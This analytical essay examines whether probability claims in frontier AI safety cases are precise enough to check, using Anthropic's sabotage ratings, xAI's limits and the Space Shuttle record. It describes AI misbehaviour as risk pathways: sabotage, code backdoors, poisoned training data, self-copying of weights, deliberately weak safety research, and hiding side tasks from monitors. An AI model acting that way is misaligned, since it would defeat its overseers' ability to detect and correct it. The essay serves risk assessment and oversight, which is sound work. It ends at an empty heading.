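# Auditing probability claims in frontier AI safety cases

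## What does a probability claim in a safety case say?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil installations write safety cases for their regulators. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Such a case typically concludes with a probability claim, a statement that the chance of some event is below a certain level. A developer may give the level as a number ("less than one in a million per year") or as a phrase ("very unlikely"). The same words can have at least four meanings, depending on the kind of chance the developer had in mind, so the intended meaning must be clear before anyone can check the claim against later events.

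### The parts of a safety case and where they come from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case for an AI model might look like. The top-level claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. For illustration, the paper defines "unacceptable" as a probability of one in ten million or more per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Sub-claims that the model lacks particular dangerous abilities support the top-level claim. The evidence for the sub-claims includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous. If a test result turns out to be wrong, a reader can trace which sub-claims lose their support. The case must also specify the version of the model it covers, the model's safeguards, who has access to it and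 how long the argument should hold. AI developers also publish risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risk from their models, usually with less rigour than a full safety case. The probability claims in these reports raise the same questions.

Safety cases originated in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Until then, regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had checked designs against fixed rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics doubted that following rules made companies think about the safety of the whole system. Safety cases spread as the alternative, and were later adopted in defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners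 think they do.

Safety cases can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, described the aircraft's safety case in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The original manufacturers had spent four years on it and concluded that the aircraft was safe, but they had neither closed off nor properly mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave called the general problem "paper safety" and wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming that a system was safe.

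In its new guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks companies to point out where their own case is optimistic, uncertain or weak. The guide still has an appendix on the Nimrod. ONR announced the guide in June 2026, in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, as part of an effort to turn safety cases back into practical documents that operators use.

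Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for AI largely because nobody knew how to write good rules for it. The technology was changing fast, experts had little confidence in any particular precaution, and developers knew far more about their systems than regulators did, so it made sense to require developers to argue that their systems were safe. Writing out the argument would also expose gaps in risk assessments, which were new and probably contained errors.

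Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI safety cases leave out much of what made the original safety cases convincing. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced hazards at every stage of development, with testing as one step among many. AI safety cases tend to rest on tests having found nothing bad by the time of release. If that is right, a low probability in an AI safety case is only as reliable as the tests' ability to detect problems.

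### Four meanings of "the probability is below X"

Risk analysts use "probability" to mean either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is how often something happens per run, query or year. It is a fact about the world that people can estimate by counting. A credence is a degree of belief that a statement is true. An engineer who says that a type of valve sticks once in 10,000 operations is reporting a frequency. If the engineer says there is a 10% chance that a particular valve has a crack, that is a credence, because the valve either has a crack or doesn't. A claim can combine the two, as when the engineer is 90% sure that the valves stick less than once in 10,000 operations.

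Suppose a developer writes "the probability is below X" about a chatbot helping someone make a nerve agent. This may be a frequency per query, meaning that the chatbot gives usable instructions in fewer than, say, one in 100,000 requests for them. Testers can estimate this frequency by sending requests and counting how many produce usable instructions, but the estimate applies only to requests like the ones they sent.

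The developer may instead mean the chance that the model has a capability, such as a less than 5% chance that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. With a given set of tools, the model either can do this or can't, so the 5% is a credence that reflects how much the testers know, not a frequency over repeated events. One successful demonstration would prove that the capability exists, but not that 5% was a bad estimate, because about one in twenty of the statements to which a good forecaster gives 5% should turn out true.

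A third kind of claim gives the chance of a harm over a period, such as a less than one in 10,000 chance that somebody uses the model to carry out a nerve-agent attack within a year of its release. Much of that chance depends on factors outside the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the number of malicious actors, their capacity and willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. In aviation, a claim of this form is close to a frequency, because fleets log enormous numbers of flight hours. A single AI model has only one first year, so a probability for that year is a credence, whatever modelling went into it.

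Finally, the developer may be stating its credence that the safety argument is sound, as in "we are 95% confident that our argument contains no serious flaw". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier safety engineers in treating confidence as a degree of belief in the top-level claim, where zero means no confidence that the argument adequately supports the claim and one means complete confidence. Calculating this figure from the parts of an argument is hard.

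Confusing one meaning of a probability claim with another can produce large errors. A failure rate of one in ten million is small for a single query, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail about 100 times a day. We can't tell from the rate alone whether any of those failures would lead to harm.

The gap between the third meaning and the fourth is just as wide, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument in a risk assessment is sound. Analysts who work out a probability of catastrophe from their argument have really worked out P(X | A), the probability given that the argument is sound. The quantity that matters to everyone else is

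P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, analysts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic, since one statistical estimate they cite is that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction under close scrutiny.

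Ord and colleagues grant that doubts about an argument might just as well lower the probability of an ordinary risk, but when the stated figure is already minute, practically any alternative is higher. The formula applies directly to an AI developer that reports a one-in-a-billion chance of harm and 95% confidence in its argument. If the chance of harm given a flawed argument is again one in a thousand, the overall chance is about one in 20,000, and the one-in-a-billion figure contributes almost nothing to it.

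### What a checkable claim has to contain

Later evidence can test a claim only if the claim fixes five things: the event, the system and its safeguards, the population of uses, the period, and the number with its confidence level. Here is an invented claim that has all of them:

> During 2027, version 2 of Model M, with the input filter on, will give a usable answer to fewer than one in 100,000 of the requests for help making a nerve agent that users send through its public website. A named panel of chemists will judge whether each answer is usable. The figure is an upper bound at 95% confidence.

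Take away any one part and the claim stops being checkable.

| Part left out | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Event (an answer that the panel judges usable) | The claim shrinks to "harmful answers". When a bad answer comes to light, critics call it harmful and the developer replies that any chemistry textbook contains as much. |
| System and safeguards (version 2, filter on) | A failure may come from an updated version, or from a copy that a business customer runs without the filter. Nobody can say whether it counts. |
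| Population of uses (all requests for help in making a nerve agent) | A hundred usable answers are one in 10,000 if the developer divides by a million such requests, and one in 100 million if it divides by ten billion queries of every kind. The first figure breaks the claim and the second satisfies it. |
| Period (2027) | No date arrives on which anyone can score the claim, and a failure that follows the discovery of a new trick can always fall outside the time the developer had in mind. |
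| Number and confidence level (one in 100,000, 95%) | No observed rate clearly contradicts "very unlikely". With a number but no confidence level, a measured rate of one in 50,000 might refute a firm upper bound or might be ordinary error around a best guess. |

The 95% in the invented claim describes the statistical method used. If the testing were repeated many times, the method's upper bound would lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that the whole safety argument is 95% likely to be correct. The method relies on the assumption that the test requests resemble those real users will send, and that assumption may be the weakest part of the case.

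Claims about harm need more detail still. Koessler and colleagues also want developers to state where in the world the harm counts, what kind of causation counts (would the harm have occurred without the model?) and the baseline for measuring any increase. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The time period matters too. A twelve-month window fits the business year but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

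The number also depends on how broadly the event is defined. US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone comparing the old debris limit with the new combined limit would think the rules had become about three times as lax.

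### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

To judge whether a probability is low enough, a developer needs a limit to compare it with. A risk threshold sets that limit directly, as a level of probability and severity of harm above which the risk is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The FAA's guidance circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on calculating the average probability per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry uses two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, the usual rule is to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

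AI developers mostly work instead with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or make a stronger safety argument. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, lists its member companies' thresholds as of May 2025. OpenAI's "High" threshold was the ability to give novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's comparable threshold was the ability to "significantly" assist people with a basic scientific education, compared with what they could find online in 2023. Neither threshold includes a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the companies' policies, gave OpenAI 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because OpenAI described severe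 harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attached no probability to any specific risk.

The main reason for this preference is that abilities are easier to measure. Testers can give a model a task and see how it does. To estimate the risk of an attack, they would need data on incidents, which are few, and knowledge of potential attackers, which intelligence agencies have and companies do not. Koessler and colleagues add that a numerical limit on risk tempts companies to produce low estimates. In 2024 they advised setting risk thresholds first, using them to set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

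Relying on capability thresholds seems sensible, but it makes safety claims harder to check afterwards. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a capability threshold captures the possibility of harm but leaves out much of what determines its likelihood. A developer that reports a model as below the threshold has made a claim about what the model can do. Getting from there to "catastrophe is unlikely" takes a separate argument, which Buhl and colleagues insist a safety case must supply.

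The wording is also a problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes testing risk thresholds by whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on the same model. This is a good test, and it would work for capability thresholds too. Words like "significant" and "meaningful" make such agreement doubtful, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what they mean.

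The baseline can also change from one release to the next. Some developers measure the added risk of a new model against their own previous model or a competitor's, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, together they add a full percentage point, yet developers could truthfully describe each increase as small.

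## What have AI developers claimed, and are the claims precise enough to check?

Since 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been rating the risk that a model working inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The company first called this "sabotage risk" and now calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Its assessments are up to 186 pages long, and each ends with a rating of a few words. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal. xAI and Magic have set numerical limits in their policies, but not on the chance of a catastrophe.

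### Anthropic's ratings from 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic finished a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number because it did not think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk".

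The rating rested largely on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when a tester told it to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. The claims about reliability and concealment are much easier to check than the rating. In a test called SHADE-Arena, for example, the model had to carry out a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor catching it. With extended reasoning switched on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task. Another tester could rerun that test and get a different result, but there is no equivalent test for the "very low" rating.

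METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low". Anthropic had written "very low", so it is unclear whether METR was endorsing that rating or putting the risk slightly higher.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) extended the exercise to four threats. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that the company's models help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated automated research "very low" risk and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

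The sabotage rating had barely changed since the pilot, although it now applied to a newer model. In the pilot, Anthropic counted Opus 4's trouble with long tasks as a reason for reassurance. By February, it wrote that Opus 4.6 could do many kinds of work that take a human specialist hours, though not with complete reliability. The first description is based on how long the model works and the second on how long a person would need, so the size of the change is unclear. Anthropic may well have been right to keep the rating, since it also relied on monitoring and on audits of the model's goals. But readers can't tell whether the risk stayed the same or rose tenfold, because "very low" could describe both levels.

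The "very low" band evidently covers a range of risk levels. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a stronger model, Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's account of how it tested them, gave the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Readers could see that the two ratings disagreed, but to work out from the evidence which was wrong, they would have needed to know where "very low" ends.

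The February report contains one number that bears on the size of the danger. Anthropic prioritised forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives a proportional rise of 50% or more as an example. The footnote doesn't state a baseline, so the absolute increase is unclear: a 50% rise would add half a percentage point to a 1% chance of catastrophe, but five points to a 10% chance. Anthropic said it used "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

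The report also addresses how large the risk would be if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a sensible question because it stops each company from shifting responsibility to the others. But the answer describes a hypothetical industry, so nobody can check it by counting incidents.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had also changed the definition of the event it was rating. In February, sabotage meant raising the risk of "future catastrophic outcomes", either inadvertently or in pursuit of dangerous goals. In August the outcomes were "significantly harmful", and the threat no longer included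 sloppy code or honest mistakes, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The August definition covers less severe harm but fewer causes, so the two ratings don't measure quite the same thing.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low" in August

The August document, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), has a much more explicit structure than its predecessors. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains it step by step. Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, left unmitigated, from misaligned computations in the two models the report covers. These are Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Expected harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

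So the rating is a probability multiplied by an amount of harm, not a probability alone. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a one in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, so the same rating would fit both.

The definition of "misaligned" is also hard to apply. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Anthropic adds that this understanding might require tools that do not yet exist, and that the computation need not be observable. The definition is a reasonable description of what people worry about, but nobody can yet count the cases that meet it.

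Anthropic then divides the risk into parts. It sets aside misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, and harm that arrives by a route outside its list of eight pathways. The pathways include deliberately weak work on safety research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data for later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. What remains is the "covered" risk, which comes from three sources:

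- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect a broad range of inputs and so ought to show up in training or tests
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions so narrow that training and tests could plausibly miss it

For each source, Anthropic multiplies three factors and adds up the results:

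covered risk = sum of (probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated).

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* collects the ratings that Anthropic gives these factors. Arranged by source, they look like this:

| Source of risk | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
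| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, in a single claim that also covers expected harm | See previous column | Low |

All the ratings are given in words. The gap in the table matters because pervasive misalignment is the worst case and could do enormous harm. Suppose that harm amounts to one full catastrophe. One reader might put "very low" at 5% and "somewhat low" at 40%, which gives a 2% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe. Another might choose 0.1% and 20%, which gives 0.02%. Both readings are fair, but their results differ by a factor of 100.

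The report has a section of definitions, but the ones Mowshowitz goes through are for terms such as "pervasive", "severe" and "unmitigated". Neither that walk-through nor the table in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* gives a probability range for the ratings "low" or "very low". Other fields do define such ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a chance of at most 10%, while the official standard for US intelligence analysts uses it for 5% to 20%. Because these scales differ, anyone who uses the phrase has good reason to say which scale they mean.

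A safety case also has to combine its verbal probabilities. Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" from four supporting claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". How strongly they support the conclusion together depends on how independent they are. If each body of evidence were three times as likely to arise with a sound model as with a misaligned one, four independent bodies of evidence would shift the odds by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If all four rested on a single assumption, the factor could be as small as three. The four overlap at least somewhat, because several of the arguments assume that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence.

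Mowshowitz disputes the mitigation rating for the same source of risk, arguing that if a model were pervasively misaligned and Anthropic didn't know, Anthropic's detection would already have failed and would be unlikely to have prevented the harm. I think the objection is right about the arithmetic, because the third factor has to describe a case where the misalignment exists and has gone unnoticed, and monitoring probably works worse than usual in that case. Anthropic partly allows for this by claiming only that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, and it relies mainly on the misalignment being improbable.

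Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" for the covered risk, but settled on "low" because it had become less certain. This is defensible because, as the formula from Ord and colleagues showed, a possible flaw in an argument can contribute more risk than the argument's own estimate. But with only a verbal rating, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the analysis and how much from doubt about the analysis. The adjustment may also have been unnecessary. Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk was already at least "low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

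### What other developers have put in their policies

In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, which can't be scored because it makes no claim about any model. But OpenAI does make decisions that depend on how likely a model is to have a dangerous capability. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. To "rule out" a capability is to put its probability below some level, but the phrase does not specify that level.

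xAI has been more willing to use numbers. Its risk management framework of August 2025 requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons before release. It also requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true.

Anyone who has the test questions can easily check these limits. They are frequencies on a fixed set of prompts and are only loosely connected to catastrophe. Suppose a model answers exactly one in 20 restricted queries, and a user words a request in 20 different ways. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the user would get at least one answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Still, the example shows that a model could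 exactly meet xAI's limit and offer little protection against a persistent user.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, said in its July 2024 policy that a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, would trigger a full programme of tests for dangerous capabilities. The score measures programming skill and does not estimate how dangerous a model is.

These two policies give precise numbers for something other than the risk, while Anthropic's ratings describe the risk directly but vaguely. Neither gives outsiders a probability of catastrophe to hold the company to.

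### Would numbers be better than words?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI risk, argued in September 2026 that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. The history of "very low" supports her criticism of the headline ratings, but the criticism applies less to the claims behind those ratings. For example, "unreliable at tasks of more than tens of minutes" is rough, but a tester could disprove it.

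Two others in the debate are wary of using numbers. Bowman says the term "safety case" implies statistics on how often things fail, which the AI field lacks. Gold objects that giving numbers implies expertise that nobody has.

Bowman's description is correct. Aircraft makers have long records of how components fail, and no AI developer has anything similar for sabotage. But the lack of records is an argument against presenting a credence as though it were a frequency, which a developer can avoid by labelling the number as a judgement.

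Some parts of Anthropic's argument do involve frequencies. To support its claim that harm is likely to be mitigated, the company reasons that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that the monitors would probably catch at least one. Suppose monitors watch half of the model's activity and catch half of the attempts they see. Each attempt then has a 25% chance of detection, and if attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰). These figures are made up, but a developer could measure the real ones, at least in staged tests. The real figures would also show how much the chance of detection depends on the number of attempts, which is unclear from the word "likely". Anthropic had already conceded in the pilot report that its evidence about the model gave less reassurance against harm from one-off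 actions.

Gold's objection is harder to answer. A figure such as 0.3% looks like the result of a calculation, and readers may trust it more than they should. Koessler and colleagues' worry about incentives applies too, since a company that must publish a number has a reason to find a small one. But calling a risk "very low" also implies expertise, because someone with no idea of the probability would have no basis for saying it. If a company's experts can only place the risk between one in 100,000 and one in 50, publishing that range would admit their ignorance more candidly than calling the risk "very low".

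Even without the consensus that Anthropic said it could not reach, a company could ask 20 people who know the evidence for their separate estimates and publish the spread. If the estimates ranged from one in a million to one in ten, that would be worth knowing, and the phrase "very low" would hide it.

I think the strongest reason to state probabilities as numbers is that companies already make decisions that depend on them. In the February report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test because the risks were low. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected toll is ten million deaths at a probability of one in 100, and 1,000 deaths at one in a million. A benefit that easily outweighs 1,000 deaths may not outweigh ten million. Anyone who concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks has therefore, in effect,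 assumed an upper limit on the probability. Publishing that limit would require no expertise beyond what the decision already assumed.

So Cotra has the stronger argument about headline ratings, provided that developers give ranges and say that the ranges are credences. xAI's limits show that a number is not enough if it describes the wrong event.

### A "very low" rating rewritten

In February 2026, Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". A checkable version of that claim might read as follows, with the invented parts in italics.

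> The chance is below *one in 100* that Claude Opus 4.6, while working *inside Anthropic* under the safeguards described in the February report, will do any of *three* things without permission between *1 March 2026* and *28 February 2027*: copy its own weights to a computer outside the company, keep a copy of itself running on the company's machines *for more than a day*, or hide a backdoor in code *that goes into use*. If an incident comes to light by *31 December 2027*, *five reviewers, three of them from outside Anthropic,* will decide *by majority vote* whether it counts. *At least 18 of the 20* people who assessed the evidence put the chance below *one in 100*.

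The model, the safeguards and the three acts (self-copying, unauthorised internal copies and code backdoors) come from Anthropic, which lists the acts among its eight pathways. All the other details, including the probability, had to be invented.

The acts replace the original event because no panel could judge whether an incident had raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half. The substitution is fair for these three pathways because, if a catastrophe by one of them requires the act, any upper limit on the chance of the act also applies to the catastrophe. It leaves out the other five pathways. One of them, deliberately weak safety research, is particularly hard to include because a reviewer would struggle to tell it from ordinary poor work.

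The phrase "very low but not negligible" fits one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 as well as it fits one in 100. Anthropic's assessors could narrow down the probability far better than an outsider can.

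## What later evidence could confirm or refute a low probability?

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe from its model at one in 10,000 a year, and a critic puts it at one in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would support the developer's estimate only very weakly, because the chance of that outcome is 99.9% if the developer is right and still 90.4% if the critic is right.

Statisticians measure how strongly later evidence favors one claim over another with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first claim divided by its probability under the second. Both sides have to state a number before anyone can calculate it.

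| Observation | Chance if the developer is right | Chance if the critic is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years | 99.9% | 90.4% | 1.1 to 1 for the developer |
| A hundred quiet years | 99.0% | 36.6% | 2.7 to 1 for the developer |
| A catastrophe in a given year | 0.01% | 1% | 100 to 1 for the critic |

A reader updates on the evidence by multiplying their starting odds by the ratio. Someone who thought the two claims equally likely would be 52% confident in the developer's claim after ten years without a catastrophe, and 1% confident after a single catastrophe. Even a reader who began 99% sure of the developer's figure would drop to about even odds after one catastrophe. About 460 years without a catastrophe would favour the developer's claim as strongly as one catastrophe favours the critic's.

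A period without known events is also weaker evidence if some events are missed. If only half of all such events came to light, ten years without a known event would favour the developer's estimate by just 1.05 to 1. Everyone would notice a catastrophe, but a stolen copy of a model or a hidden backdoor could go undetected for years.

These problems largely don't affect claims about failure rates per query, because testers can send a model thousands of requests and bound its failure rate even if it never fails. For a claim about a rare harm in a single year, the three main ways to get more evidence are to pool many claims, count near misses, and measure what the safety argument depends on.

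### Pooling many claims

Suppose developers make 100 statements such as "this model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent" and give each a 1% chance of proving false. If the 1% is right and the statements are independent, one will be false on average, and five or more will be false only about 0.3% of the time. If the true chance is 5%, five or more will be false 56% of the time. Finding exactly five false statements would favour 5% over 1% by about 62 to 1. Finding none would also be evidence, favouring 1% over 5% by about 62 to 1.

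This is a test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It can be used on credences about capabilities, which no single outcome can confirm or refute. It can also be used on credences that a safety argument is sound, if someone later examines each argument closely enough to find its flaws.

The assumption that the statements are independent is weak, because developers use similar tests and one flaw in a shared method could falsify many statements together. Suppose the 100 statements form ten groups of ten, and the statements in each group are either all true or all false. The chance that five or more are false is then nearly 10%, even if every 1% estimate was accurate.

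A developer could make its record look better by including claims about dangers that nobody takes seriously, so someone has to set the list of claims in advance and score every one.

If five of 100 models turn out to be dangerous, a forecaster who gave each a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which models to worry about. A scoring rule can penalise this. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Summed over the 100 models, this forecaster's score is 4.75, and lower is better. Another forecaster gave 50% to each of ten models, including all five dangerous ones, and zero to the rest. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 2.5.

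The Brier score is also "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

For very low probabilities, though, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who said one in 100 from one who said one in 10,000, even after the event has happened. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, separates them much more clearly in that case. It equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

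| Stated chance | Brier penalty if the event happens | Logarithmic penalty if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |

The gap of 4.6 between the two logarithmic penalties is the natural logarithm of 100, the likelihood ratio from the opening example. The penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so developers ought to be careful about saying that they have "ruled out" a capability.

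Proper scoring encourages honesty only in people who care about their score. It would therefore work better for individual assessors than for a company that needs a low figure to release a model, especially if an outsider kept the scores.

Pooling also becomes less informative as the probabilities shrink. Among a hundred claims of one in 10,000, the chance of any failure is about 1%, so a clean record is very likely whether the figure is right or ten times too low. Scorers would need about 2,600 independent claims without a failure to favour one in 10,000 over one in 1,000 by ten to one.

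### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flights tested two very different estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Managers at NASA put it at about one in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers at about one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman compared these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 loss of the Challenger. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

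He found a similar spread of estimates for the main engines alone. Management again said one in 100,000, while the manufacturer's engineers said one in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre one in 300, and an independent consultant one or two in 100.

The range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about one in 25, had failed. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. Because the Shuttle did, they said, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to one or that it ought to be. When a low probability in an AI safety case matches the company's target, readers might likewise ask whether it describes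 the actual risk or what the risk ought to be.

The Shuttle first flew in April 1981, and its first 24 flights all returned safely. That record favoured the managers' risk estimate of one in 100,000 per flight over the engineers' estimate of one in 100 by less than 1.3 to 1. On 28 January 1986 a seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed and all seven crew members died. This loss favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, records that seven more people died on 1 February 2003 when Columbia, damaged by debris during launch, broke up on its return. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, counts 133 successful missions and two losses. If the risk was the same on every flight, that record favours the engineers' estimate by about 260,000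 to 1.

Feynman collected the engineers' opinions after Challenger, so hindsight may have helped them. But *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares predictions with a later reconstruction and shows that at least one analyst had produced a high estimate before the accident. The table compares the main estimates with the record.

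| Source of the figure | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Flight record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135 |
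| NASA's retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The retrospective estimate comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied the risk model NASA had developed by the end of the programme to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents exposed them, and by the end it had fallen by almost a factor of ten.

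If the risk of loss was one in 12 on every flight, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. That makes the early record look like luck, but the record alone can't establish this, because 24 successes followed by a loss favour one in 12 over one in 100 by only 1.3 to 1. Counting losses was enough to discredit the managers' estimate, but the case that the engineers were also too optimistic depends on Hamlin's model.

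Better analysis at the time would have helped only partly. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have found about a fifth of the true risk. Most of the risk it would have missed came from hazards that were known but underrated. Engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle, but earlier successes had made people overconfident.

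### Counting near misses

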